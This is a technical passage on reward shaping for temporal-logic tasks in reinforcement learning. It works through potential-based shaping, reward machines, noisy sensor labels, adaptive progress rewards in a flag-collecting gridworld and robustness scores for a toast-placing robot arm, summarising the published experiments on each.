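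A changing potential can upset the cancellation. Suppose a state had a potential of 2 when the robot arrived, and an update raises it to 3 before the robot leaves. If the program uses the new value for the departure, the sum for a state reached on the first step contains 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.9 where it should contain 0. Devlin and Kudenko avoid this by recording the time of each visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

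Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. Each state's potential then appears twice in the sum with the same value, so the terms cancel as before. Their proof covers endless runs, so the rule about end states must still be added.

They tested the formula with potentials that contained no useful information. An agent had to solve a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. One version gave each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. Another drew the potential between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Neither potential converged. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, agents with and without shaping all learned the 41-step route.

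The result is weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping then preserves the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe outcome worth 5 and a stage where the two agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to get the payoff of 10 less than 10% of the time. With random shaping they learned it more often, and they never settled on the losing combination. The random rewards changed how the agents explored, and therefore which equilibrium they reached.

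Other parts of modern training programs can interfere with the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when guarantees like this one still hold with such parts, including replay buffers, which store old experiences for reuse, and reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training. If the scale changes during a run, for example, two terms that should cancel may differ in size.

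### Slow learning and unfinished training

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how long an agent takes to find it. In Devlin and Kudenko's maze, agents with shaping took longer to learn the route than agents without it.

A result by Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, helps to explain when shaping speeds up learning. Q-learning with a fixed potential makes the same updates as Q-learning without shaping whose initial estimates for each state are set to Φ(s). In the corridor, the shaped agent starts with estimates of 0, and its first step forward earns 1.1, which is 1.1 more than it expected. The unshaped agent starts with an estimate of −2 for that step and arrives in a state with an estimate of −1. Discounted, that is −0.9, again 1.1 more than it expected. Both agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing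 estimates, as most do. (Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails for a potential that changes, because initial estimates cannot anticipate later changes.)

A fixed potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state, and a better guess helps more. Suppose the designer could set Φ to the best return obtainable from each state, which is 1 at one step from the goal, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three. From two steps away, a step forward then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step back earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 ≈ −0.17. The agent could choose the right action by comparing immediate rewards, without learning anything about future rewards, but a designer who knew these values would have little need to train it.

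A poor guess can leave the agent worse off if training stops early. Suppose that Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the robot is in a dead end, one step from the goal but separated from it by a wall. The route around the wall takes 40 steps. Standing still earns 0.1 per step, while the first step out of the dead end earns −0.8. Over an endless run, the discounted rewards total 1.0 for standing still and about 1.016 for going to the goal, so leaving is better, as the theorem requires. But the margin is only 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016, and the agent has to learn about all 40 steps before its estimates can reflect that difference. An agent whose training ends before then may well stay beside the wall, moving around less than an untrained agent would.

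Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If discounting makes a completion reward favour a quick, risky route over a slow, certain one, the difference in expected return between the two routes stays the same whatever potential the designer adds. To make the agent prefer the route more likely to satisfy the specification, the designer has to change the discount factor or the completion reward.

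## Reward machines in an office gridworld

Potential-based shaping speeds up learning only if the potential is a good estimate of each state's value. If the task comes from a specification, a program can compute such an estimate from the automaton. Camacho and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2019, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues tested it more widely in *Reward Machines* (2020).

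### The office and its machine

Both papers explain the method using a small simulated office. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. Some cells contain a coffee station, the mail, the office where deliveries go, or a decoration, which breaks if the agent steps on it. The agent should fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking any decorations. It receives a reward of 1 for the delivery and 0 for everything else.

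Camacho and colleagues write this task in a version of LTL for finite runs. The agent must get coffee, later reach the office, and never step on a decoration. Once it has coffee, it may reach the office only at the final step, so that it cannot earn the reward twice.

Software translates the formula into a reward machine. In a simple reward machine, each transition outputs a number. More general machines output a whole reward function, which can also depend on the environment's state and the agent's action. The machine for the coffee task is simple and has four states:

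- the start, where the agent has no coffee;
- "coffee held";
- "delivered", which ends the run with the task done;
- "broken", which ends the run in failure.

### Computing the potentials

The program computes the potentials by ignoring the map and treating the reward machine as a small MDP. The MDP's states are the machine's states and its actions are the labels, as though the agent could get coffee or reach the office in a single step at any time.

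The program then solves this MDP by value iteration. Every value starts at 0. In each sweep, the program goes through the states that do not end the run and sets

v(u) = the largest value of [reward + γv(next state)] over all labels

until a sweep changes nothing. With γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives "coffee held" a value of 1, because a delivery earns 1 and ends the run. The start stays at 0, because the program updates it before "coffee held". The second sweep raises the start to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third changes nothing.

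The potential Φ is the negative of the value, so it is −0.9 at the start, −1 once the agent has coffee, and 0 in both end states. The shaping term for each transition is γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

| Transition | Task reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no change | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Start to coffee held | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Start to broken | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
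| Coffee held, no change | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coffee held to delivered | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Coffee held to broken | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

Breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1, for the same reason that falling into the pit earned a reward in the corridor. Camacho and colleagues point out that the agent gets this reward only once, while an agent that avoids decorations can keep collecting small rewards. Over an endless run, however, those small rewards add up to 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as breaking a decoration on the first step. Both behaviors also earn the same under the original reward, 0. Delivering the coffee on step n earns 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ on top of the 0.9, so it is still the best policy.

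### Why the potential is negative

The potential falls from −0.9 to −1 when the agent takes the coffee, whereas designers usually choose one that rises as the agent gets closer to finishing. Both papers say that the minus sign encourages the agent to move towards completion, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that an idle step earns 0.1 with coffee but 0.09 without. However, the step that takes the coffee earns 0, which is less than an idle step, and over an endless run this loss cancels the gain from idling with coffee.

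With the opposite sign, the reward would be −0.09 or −0.1 for an idle step, −0.9 or −1 for breaking a decoration, and 0 for taking or delivering the coffee. The useful move would then have the highest immediate reward at each stage, so the opposite sign looks like the better choice.

The minus sign probably helps by lowering the agent's initial estimates. In the gridworlds, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every Q-learning estimate at 2, which is more than the agent can earn in the coffee task. Untried actions therefore look attractive, and the agent tries them all. Wiewiora showed that shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to these estimates, which here lowers them to 1.1 at the start and 1 once the agent has coffee. The highest possible returns are 0.9 and 1, so the lowered estimates still encourage exploration but need much less correction. The opposite sign would raise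 them to 2.9 and 3.

If the estimates start at 0, the minus sign discourages exploration instead. An idle step earns 0.09, while the estimates for untried actions are still 0, so the agent tends to repeat the idle step. Stepping on a decoration earns 0.9 at once, and an agent that has never made a delivery has no reason to avoid it.

### Where shaping helped and where it did not

Camacho and colleagues compared Q-learning on the product with a method called QRM, with and without shaping. QRM uses counterfactual experience and keeps separate estimates for each state of the machine. They ran each method 30 times in three environments:

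- the office, with four tasks, for about 20,000 training steps;
- a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks such as collecting wood and iron and then using a factory to make a bridge, for about 600,000 steps;
- water world, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls, sometimes in a set order, for about 2 million steps.

Shaping considerably improved QRM in the two gridworlds but did not help in water world. The agent kept its estimates in a table in the gridworlds, but used a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), in water world because positions and speeds there are continuous.

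Toro Icarte and colleagues found similar results with more methods. They tested counterfactual experience with one set of estimates for all the machine's states, and a hierarchical method that learns a separate skill for each of the machine's transitions.

| Environment | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|
| Office | Helped Q-learning and counterfactual experience, hurt the hierarchical method |
| Minecraft-like grid | Helped Q-learning and counterfactual experience, did not help the hierarchical method |
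| Water world, all ten tasks | Hurt every method |

Shaping added almost nothing to the running time. Toro Icarte and colleagues were unsure why it hurt the hierarchical method, and some other settings of the bonus and the initial estimates reversed the result. Camacho and colleagues called the water world result counter-intuitive. The initial estimates may partly explain it, since a neural network's estimates usually start near 0, where the minus sign discourages exploration.

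The hierarchical method also adds a progress reward, an extra 1 that each skill earns for completing its transition. In the office, this method learned faster at first than counterfactual experience but ended with a worse policy. Its coffee skill goes to the nearest coffee station, even when another station would make the whole trip shorter. Because the bonus is not potential-based, the skills it produces are not guaranteed to combine into the best policy.

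The same fault appeared in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two markers. It completed about 9 laps in 1,000 steps when trained with counterfactual experience, but only about 6 with the hierarchical method, because it reached each marker at full speed and overshot it. With counterfactual experience, it learned to slow down in time to turn. A standard algorithm without either method performed no better than random after 30 million training steps.

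In a second task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for reaching the last of five markers in a line. It never had to turn, so running past each marker at full speed was close to the best policy. The hierarchical method did best, reaching the last marker in under 90 steps. Counterfactual experience took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable.

The automatic potential does not apply to either cheetah task because the method needs a simple reward machine, in which rewards depend only on the machine's transitions. The reward in these tasks also includes a small penalty for using large forces, which depends on the robot's actions.

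### When some transitions are harder than others

The potential is computed from the machine alone, as if every transition took one step. Suppose the coffee is 20 steps away and the office is another 10 steps beyond it. With γ = 0.9, the best return is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05, from the starting cell and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, once the agent has the coffee. Getting the coffee makes the best return about eight times higher, but the machine's values rise only from 0.9 to 1. Within a given stage, the potential is the same in every cell, so it doesn't help the agent find the coffee.

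A simpler potential counts edges, the transitions between different states. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*:

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u)

Here |U| is the number of states in the machine and d(u) is the smallest number of edges from u to acceptance. They follow earlier work on subgoal automata, described in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020). A program learns these automata from the events in the agent's runs, and their edges correspond to subgoals.

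The shortest path to acceptance can include an edge that the agent can never use. In Parac and colleagues' example, the reward machine for the coffee task has an edge from the start to acceptance for a cell that contains both coffee and the office. Their map has no such cell, but the edge still puts the start one step from acceptance, the same distance as the "coffee held" state. The machine has four states, so both get a potential of 4 − 1 = 3, and fetching the coffee earns no more reward than an idle step.

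Value iteration has the same problem on the flag task. A label with both orange and blue would move the machine directly from the start state to acceptance, so the start state and both one-flag states get a value of 1. The distance used by Kwon and colleagues avoids this because it also accounts for the number of labels.

Another option is to count the edges on the longest path to acceptance that never repeats a state. In the coffee example, the distance is 2 at the start and 1 with coffee, so the potentials are 2 and 3, and fetching the coffee counts as progress. But the longest path can include a detour. Suppose a machine lets the agent either go straight to the office or visit A and B first. The longest path from the start then has three edges. Reaching A leaves two, so it counts as progress even if A is in the wrong direction. With potential-based shaping, at worst this slows learning,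 but an ordinary progress reward could make the detour the best policy.

Neither count measures how hard an edge is in the environment. The exploration method of Bagatella and colleagues does take this into account.

A learned machine may also lack a stage that the task requires. Parac and colleagues describe a building where the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee station. Every run that reaches the office then includes the coffee, so a program searching for the smallest machine that fits the runs leaves out the coffee stage. The machine still identifies every completed run correctly but has no intermediate stage to reward.

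### When the labels are wrong

So far the labels have been correct, but suppose the coffee sensor fires in an empty cell. The machine moves to "coffee held", and the agent earns the completion reward when it reaches the office, even though it has no coffee. Potential-based shaping cannot prevent this, because it preserves the best policy for the reward that the machine outputs, and here that reward is wrong. An agent might learn to visit cells where the sensor often misfires. Parac and colleagues note that wrong labels can make agents skip necessary parts of a task.

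Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead of assuming that it knows the current one. This set of probabilities is called a belief. In their example, the office has 108 cells, of which two contain coffee. The sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there, and correctly stays silent 99% of the time when it is not. If the sensor fires, the probability that the cell contains coffee is

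(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Cells without coffee outnumber cells with it 53 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms is enough to make the probability this low. After this reading, the belief is about 0.35 for the start and 0.65 for "coffee held". The policy receives these probabilities along with the environment state.

The potential of a belief is the average of the states' potentials, weighted by their probabilities. In a worked example, Parac and colleagues take an agent that is certain to be at the start and then becomes equally likely to have the coffee or to have finished. The potentials are 3 for the start, 3 for "coffee held" and 4 for acceptance. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term is

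0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) − 3 = 0.15

The sensor reading alone earns nothing extra with these potentials, because the start and "coffee held" both have a potential of 3. With the longest-path potentials of 2 and 3, the reading would earn

0.9 × (0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 3) − 2 ≈ 0.39

A program that treated the reading as certain would give a reward of 0.7, and one that ignored the reading would give −0.2. Using the belief therefore reduces the reward for progress that may not have happened.

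The belief can still become too confident because the update treats every reading as new evidence, even if the agent has not moved. If the agent stays in the same cell and the sensor keeps firing, the probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Parac and colleagues report that this made little practical difference in their experiments. An earlier method avoids the problem by training a neural network with memory to interpret repeated readings, but it needs correct labels during training.

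The main reward also depends on the belief. At each step, the agent earns the rise in the probability of acceptance minus the rise in the probability of rejection, so it can earn reward for a delivery it has not made. As a partial safeguard, the program learns a new machine if the final beliefs disagree too much with the environment's reports of whether a run has ended and whether it succeeded. The method assumes that these reports are always correct.

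The guarantee also requires the potential to be 0 in both end states, but Parac and colleagues set it to 4 for acceptance and minus infinity for rejection, which they replace with a large negative number in practice. If rejection had a potential of −1,000, an agent one step from the office would do better to wait forever than to accept a 1% risk of breaking a decoration. In this gridworld the agent's moves always work as intended, so it can walk around the decorations.

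### Results with noisy sensors

Parac and colleagues trained agents with PPO and compared four approaches: Prob-IRM, a correct machine written by hand, the learning method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (which treats every label as correct), and a neural network with memory but no machine. In the main tests, they varied the noise only in the sensors for the first events in the task, so that a detection was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

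When the task was to deliver coffee, or coffee and mail, Prob-IRM succeeded consistently at every noise level and did about as well as the handwritten machine. It took longer to train because it had to learn the machine first. The method that treated its labels as correct did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones, and the network without a machine never succeeded consistently. Prob-IRM also solved three water world tasks at every noise level.

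The researchers trained Prob-IRM on the coffee task with and without shaping to isolate its effect. Agents with shaping learned faster, but their final returns were only slightly higher. The method's tolerance of noise on this task therefore comes mostly from the belief and the learned machine. Shaping from a machine can still help a neural network learn faster, at least on a small grid and with a potential that rises towards completion.

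With sensors that were 80% accurate, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. The chance of a run without sensor errors falls exponentially with task length, so the program has few error-free examples of longer tasks from which to learn the reward machine.

In another test, the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, and Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. Every step had a small chance of a false coffee reading and a false office reading. With the handwritten machine, these chances built up over a run until the program treated the task as complete and stopped the run too early. The probability of acceptance rose more slowly with the learned machine, so this happened in fewer runs.

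## A flag-collecting agent that is paid more for half the task

Potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best if the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end. The progress reward on the flag task lacks this guarantee. Kwon and colleagues show that a robot can get more reward by collecting one flag than by collecting both, and they propose a way to correct the reward during training.

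### Three routes through the grid

The robot has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag, in either order, without first touching the yellow one. Its moves always work as intended, and γ = 0.9. Kwon and colleagues compare three policies:

- the blue-only route, which reaches a blue flag on step 10 but doesn't get to the orange flag in time;
- the finishing route, which takes the orange flag on step 16 and a blue flag in a different cell on step 20;
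- the yellow route, which walks into the yellow flag on step 5 and so ends the episode in failure.

The progress reward for a move is the amount by which it reduces the distance to acceptance. This distance is 2 at the start, 1 with one flag held, 0 at acceptance and 15 in the trap.

The idea comes from *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* by Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, which defines the length of a move triggered by k labels as 1/k instead of using a logarithm. With that definition, the distance would be 0.5 at the start and 0.25 with one flag held, so each flag covers half the distance in both versions.

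With the distances of Kwon and colleagues, each flag earns a progress reward of 1. The blue-only route therefore has a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, and the finishing route has a return of

0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.206 + 0.135 ≈ 0.34

A completion reward ranks them correctly, with 0 for the blue-only route and 0.135 for the finishing route.

Discounting causes the progress reward to rank the two routes in the wrong order. On the finishing route, the agent collects its first flag six steps later than on the blue-only route, which reduces the value of that flag from 0.387 to 0.206. The second flag adds only 0.135, less than the 0.181 lost by the delay. Without discounting, the finishing route would have a return of 2 and the blue-only route a return of 1. The finishing route also has the higher return for any γ above about 0.915.

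For the moves that collect flags, the progress reward equals Φ(next state) − Φ(state), where Φ is minus the distance. This is the shaping formula without γ. Raising the reward for the last flag above 1.34 also fixes the example. Adding the completion reward of 1 to the progress reward does this, and the finishing route then leads by 0.48 to 0.39.

The example depends on the map. If the orange flag were within 15 steps of the first blue flag, the robot could collect both by that route and earn more than 0.39.

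Chance can cause the same error without discounting. Suppose one policy always collects exactly one flag, while another collects both 40% of the time and otherwise touches yellow before taking either. The first has expected progress of 1 and the second 0.8, so the policy that never finishes scores higher. Lacerda and colleagues, who don't discount, warn that maximising progress may produce policies that get close to completing the task with high probability but have no chance of finishing it.

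### A penalty for standing still

Kwon and colleagues tried to hurry the robot along with a hybrid reward, which penalises steps that leave the automaton where it is:

- if the automaton state stays the same, the reward is −η × distance;
- if it changes, the reward is (1 − η) × progress.

The weight η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, each idle step reduces the reward by 0.2 at the start and by 0.1 once the robot holds one flag, and collecting a flag adds 0.9. A step counts as idle even if the robot is walking towards a flag.

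The yellow route now has the best return, at −0.69, compared with −1.15 for the blue-only route and −1.33 for the finishing route. On the yellow route, the robot receives four penalties of 0.2, and then the episode ends. On the finishing route, it receives 15 penalties of 0.2 and three of 0.1 on its way to the two flags.

The trap's distance of 15 does not deter the robot because the episode ends as soon as the robot enters the trap, before the penalty of 1.5 per step there can apply. If the robot had to stay in the trap until step 25, the yellow route's return would fall to about −8.5.

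No choice of η makes the finishing route best. The blue-only route has the highest return of the three when η is below about 0.045, and the yellow route does above that. For every η, the finishing route has a lower return than the blue-only route because it collects less discounted progress and more discounted penalties. Setting γ to 1 doesn't solve the problem either. With η = 0.1, the finishing route then has a return of −1.5, compared with −2.4 for the blue-only route, but the yellow route still has the highest return, at −0.8.

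### Raising the reward for the next stage

Kwon and colleagues solve this by changing the distances during training. They sort the automaton states into groups by original distance. Acceptance is group 0, the two states with one flag held are group 1, the start is group 2 and the trap is group 3. After every N episodes, the program checks how often the agent completes the task. If the success rate is below a chosen threshold, the program finds the lowest-numbered group the current policy reaches. It then adds a constant θ to the distance of every state in that group and all higher-numbered groups.

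Suppose that the robot has learned the blue-only route, which reaches group 1, and that θ = 100. The distances become 102 at the start, 101 with one flag held and 115 in the trap, while acceptance stays at 0. Moving from the start to one flag still reduces the distance by 1. Moving from one flag to acceptance now reduces it by 101, so the return of the finishing route is

0.9¹⁵ + 101 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 13.85

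The blue-only route stays at 0.39 because the update doesn't change the rewards the robot already collects. It raises the reward for the step the robot hasn't completed. The second flag only had to be worth more than 1.34, so a θ of 100 is far more than this example needs.

For the hybrid reward, the program also divides η by θ at each update. If we start again from the blue-only route, the rewards after one update are −0.52 for that route, 12.97 for the finishing route and −0.35 for the yellow route. The finishing route is now best, but touching yellow still earns more than stopping with one flag. Although η has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, the distances have grown, so an idle step is still penalized by about 0.1.

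However, the yellow route had the best return under the original hybrid reward, so a robot might well have learned it first. Its lowest-numbered group is 2, the start, so the first update raises the reward for the first flag to about 101 and leaves the second at about 1. The robot should then learn the blue-only route. The second update makes both flags worth about 101, which is the original progress reward multiplied by 101, so the blue-only route is still ahead, about 39 to 34. The finishing route moves ahead, about 48 to 39, only after a third update raises the reward for the second flag to 201.

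Potential-based shaping needs no updates. It can be added to the completion reward with a potential Φ equal to minus the original distance, except that Φ is 0 wherever an episode can end: at acceptance, in the trap and when time runs out. Since Φ is −2 at the start, shaping adds exactly 2 to every return. The table compares the rewards.

| Reward | Blue-only route | Finishing route | Yellow route |
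|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Progress | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Hybrid, η = 0.1 | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.69 |
| Progress, after one update | 0.39 | 13.85 | 0 |
| Hybrid, after one update | −0.52 | 12.97 | −0.35 |
| Completion with potential-based shaping | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.00 |

With shaping, the route that finishes the task scores highest, but the blue-only and yellow routes tie, as they do under the completion reward. If the orange flag were behind a wall, neither reward would train a robot to collect the blue flag rather than walk into the yellow one.

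### What the theorem guarantees

Kwon and colleagues prove that after some finite number of their updates, at least one policy with the highest expected return gets as far through the task as any policy can. A policy gets further if it can reach a lower-numbered group.

For the progress reward, the argument runs as follows. Suppose the best policy under the current reward stops short of a group that some other policy reaches. An update adds θ to the reward for moving beyond the point where the best policy stops. Its own return stays the same, because it never makes that move. In the worst case, the other policy makes the move only on the last step of an episode of length H, and only with probability p. Its return still rises by pγᴴ⁻¹θ. If the best policy was ahead by σ, the order therefore changes when

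θ > σ / (pγᴴ⁻¹)

The task has a limited number of groups, so the program needs to do this only a limited number of times.

On the flag task, the blue-only route was ahead by 0.046. With H = 25 and p = 1, the bound is about 0.6. It rises to 58 if p is 0.01, and to about 1,570 if p is 1 but episodes last 100 steps. The designer doesn't know σ or p in advance. A θ that is too small can be corrected, because later updates add to the same reward, but nobody can predict how many updates a task will need.

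The theorem also assumes that the agent has found the best policy for the current reward before each update. In practice, the program updates the reward after a fixed number of episodes, whether or not the agent has finished learning. If the agent hasn't found its first flag by then, the program raises the reward for that flag. Later updates then have to raise the reward for the second flag to make up the difference, as in the example with three updates.

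A more serious gap is that the theorem's guarantee depends on which groups a policy can reach, not on how likely it is to reach them. In a noisier grid, a robot on the blue-only route might drift into the orange flag 1% of the time, on step 20. Its expected progress reward would be about 0.389, still more than the 0.341 for a policy that reliably takes both flags on steps 16 and 20. Because the blue-only policy can reach acceptance, it gets "as far as possible" and satisfies the theorem with a success rate of 1%.

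The update rule doesn't correct this either. Once the lowest group is 0, the program adds θ to every distance, including that of acceptance, so the differences between them stay the same. A program that evaluated the policy from a few runs might not encounter the rare successes and so might keep raising the reward for the second flag. The method would then work better than its definition suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

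### Tests in four environments

Kwon and colleagues presented the method at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, with experiments in four environments. Three came from the earlier work on reward machines: the office, where the agent had to deliver both coffee and mail; water world, where it had to touch the red, green and blue balls in that order; and the HalfCheetah task with five markers. In the fourth, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid had to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place.

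Each environment had a deterministic version, a noisy version in which actions sometimes went wrong, and an impossible version. In the impossible office, for example, the agent could not enter the room where deliveries go, and the impossible water world had no blue balls.

The main baselines were the reward-machine methods tested in the office gridworld, all with potential-based shaping. A simpler baseline gave the agent a reward of 1 for every move that reduced the distance to acceptance. On the flag task, this reward is the same as the progress reward without updates.

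The researchers ran each method ten times. They paused training at regular intervals to test the current policy over five episodes, and recorded how often it completed the task. They also recorded a test score, with one point for each subgoal reached.

In most of the deterministic environments, agents trained with the adaptive rewards reached a 100% success rate and the highest possible score. They generally learned good policies sooner than the baselines, and the hybrid version did best overall. The simple baseline usually did worst, except on HalfCheetah, where it matched the adaptive rewards. Kwon and colleagues suggest this is because the cheetah's markers are evenly spaced, so a fixed reward of 1 for each suits the task.

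The adaptive rewards had their clearest advantage in the impossible environments, where the baselines failed to learn effectively. No method could complete these tasks, so the researchers compared only subgoal scores. They attribute the baselines' failure to potential-based shaping, which doesn't distinguish good endings, such as reaching a subgoal, from bad ones, such as hitting an obstacle. The same effect makes the blue-only and yellow routes tie in the flag task. When completion is impossible, every policy ties under a completion reward with correct shaping. The baselines were therefore tested on subgoals that their training reward gave the agent no lasting reason to pursue.

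A fairer comparison would also reward the baselines for subgoals. Kwon and colleagues tried this in the deterministic office and taxi environments, adding 1 for each intermediate step, and all the reward-machine methods got worse. They suspect that the shaping was part of the cause, because it can give positive rewards for moves that break the task's rules. But the agent could finish the task in both environments. The extra rewards would matter most in the impossible versions, where they would break the tie.

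In the noisy office, two of the reward-machine methods did better than the adaptive rewards. Kwon and colleagues think their agent may have settled for the nearer coffee station, which made the rest of the trip longer. This resembles the blue-only route, since discounting favours the plan that earns its first reward soonest. An update might not help. If the agent usually completes the longer trip, its success rate may be above the threshold, in which case the program leaves the reward unchanged. Even if the rate is below the threshold, an update would add the same amount to every distance, because the policy already reaches acceptance.

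In the impossible taxi and water world environments, the method converged with θ at 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000, though longer gaps between updates slowed it down. In the versions that the agent could complete, longer gaps helped because they gave it more time to explore before the reward changed. A designer who doesn't know whether a task is possible therefore can't be sure how long to make the gaps.

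### When partial completion is the goal

Lacerda and colleagues give an example in which partial completion is valuable. A robot has to do a security check in every office in a building, but some doors may be closed. One closed door makes the full task impossible, yet the robot should still check as many offices as it can.

Stopping halfway is therefore exploitation only if the robot could have completed the task. On the original flag map, the blue-only route is exploitation because the robot could have collected both flags but earned more by collecting only the blue one. If a wall blocks the orange flag, the same route is the best the robot can do. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the robot could have achieved, which one cannot infer from its behaviour or its return.

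Lacerda and colleagues handle both cases by ranking three aims. Their planner first maximises the probability of completing the task, then maximises expected progress, and then minimises cost, such as the time taken. Progress can never outweigh a better chance of completion, so a planner using this ranking would choose the finishing route whenever it exists. Their paper *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* describes a form of value iteration that optimises the aims in this order. Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, their planner needs a model of the environment in advance.

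Ranking completion first isn't always what people want. Suppose one plan always checks nine of ten offices but never the tenth, while another has a 1% chance of checking all ten and otherwise checks none. The ranking puts the second plan first, although most building managers would prefer the other. A large enough θ has the same effect, because it makes even a small chance of the final reward worth more than the earlier subgoals.

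Distance to acceptance is also a limited measure of task progress. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska argue in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* that the measure Lacerda and colleagues adopted suits only tasks such as visiting A, B and C in any order, and that it leads to undesirable behaviour in other tasks.

If the orange flag in the flag task is out of reach, a robot that takes the blue flag and then touches yellow gets the same progress reward as one that takes the blue flag and stays away from yellow. Under the hybrid reward it can even get more, because touching yellow ends the penalties for idle steps. The distance measures how far the robot got, but a person who wanted partial completion would probably still want the robot to avoid the yellow flag.

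Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska's example is a robot that must carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or entering the bedroom. An object partly blocks the direct route, so the robot gets through safely only 60% of the time and otherwise breaks the dishes. The route through the bedroom always gets the dishes there intact. In the task automaton, entering the bedroom and breaking the dishes lead to the same trap, so both are the same distance from acceptance.

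They instead let the user set a cost for each way of departing from the specification, extending a method for deterministic robots introduced in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015). In the example, going through the bedroom costs 1, never reaching the kitchen costs 10, and breaking the dishes costs far more. The program works out the best trade-offs between cost and probability of success, and the user chooses one. Here the user accepts a cost of 1 to raise the probability from 60% to 100%. Someone has to choose the costs by hand, and a badly chosen cost can produce a bad plan, just as a badly chosen reward can produce bad behavior in a learning agent.

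## A toast-placing robot rewarded by how nearly it satisfies a formula

The progress reward counts only moves of the automaton, so on the flag task, a robot one cell from the blue flag counts as having made no more progress than one on the far side of the grid. A robustness score also takes distances into account. It gives a whole run one number, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. A score of exactly 0 can mean either. The size of the number shows by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), Li, Vasile and Belta used such a score to train a robot arm to put a piece of bread in a toaster.

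### From a formula to a score

The basic facts are now inequalities, such as "the hand is less than 0.2 metres from the goal". A fact of the form f(s) < c has the score c − f(s). At 0.05 metres from the goal the score is 0.15, and at 0.5 metres it is −0.3. The score of a longer formula follows from the scores of its parts:

- "not A" has the score of A with its sign reversed;
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two scores;
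- "A or B" has the larger of the two;
- "always A" has the smallest score that A takes at any step;
- "eventually A" has the largest score that A takes at any step.

Suppose a run has two steps, with s = 11 and then s = 5. The condition s < 10 scores −1 at the first step and 5 at the second, so "eventually s < 10" scores 5 and "always s < 10" scores −1.

Most earlier work on robustness used signal temporal logic, in which every temporal operator needs a time limit. Li and colleagues point out that specifying a task such as putting a beer in the fridge would then require deciding how long the robot may take to open the door. If the limit were too short for the robot's motors, the robot could never satisfy the formula. Their language, truncated linear temporal logic, makes time limits optional and works on runs of any finite length.

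The score depends on the whole run, so the robot receives it only at the end, as it would a completion reward, but the score also differs between failed runs. The training algorithm collects a batch of runs, gives each one a weight proportional to e^(score/η), where η is a positive number that the algorithm calculates, and moves the policy towards the weighted average. The runs that came closest to satisfying the formula therefore count most, whereas all the weights would be equal if every run failed with a reward of 0.

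### The toast experiment

The robot was a Baxter, whose arm has seven joints and a gripper. It had to learn both how to reach the toaster and when to let go of the bread. The formula has four parts, joined by "and":

- always avoid the table and the toaster;
- eventually reach the slot;
- keep the gripper closed until the hand reaches the slot;
- whenever the hand has reached the slot, keep the gripper open from the next step on.

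The score of a run is the smallest of the four parts' scores. (The version printed in the paper has a maximum where the first part needs a minimum, so a robot could satisfy it by hitting the table but missing the toaster. The paper's own rules give a minimum, so this is probably a misprint.)

For comparison, Li and colleagues wrote a reward by hand. At each step the robot earned

−c₁ × (distance to the slot) + c₂ × (distance to the toaster) − c₃ × (gripper error)

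The gripper error is how far the gripper is from fully closed until the hand has come within 3 centimetres of the slot, and how far it is from fully open after that. The researchers tuned the three weights by hand and reported the best result.

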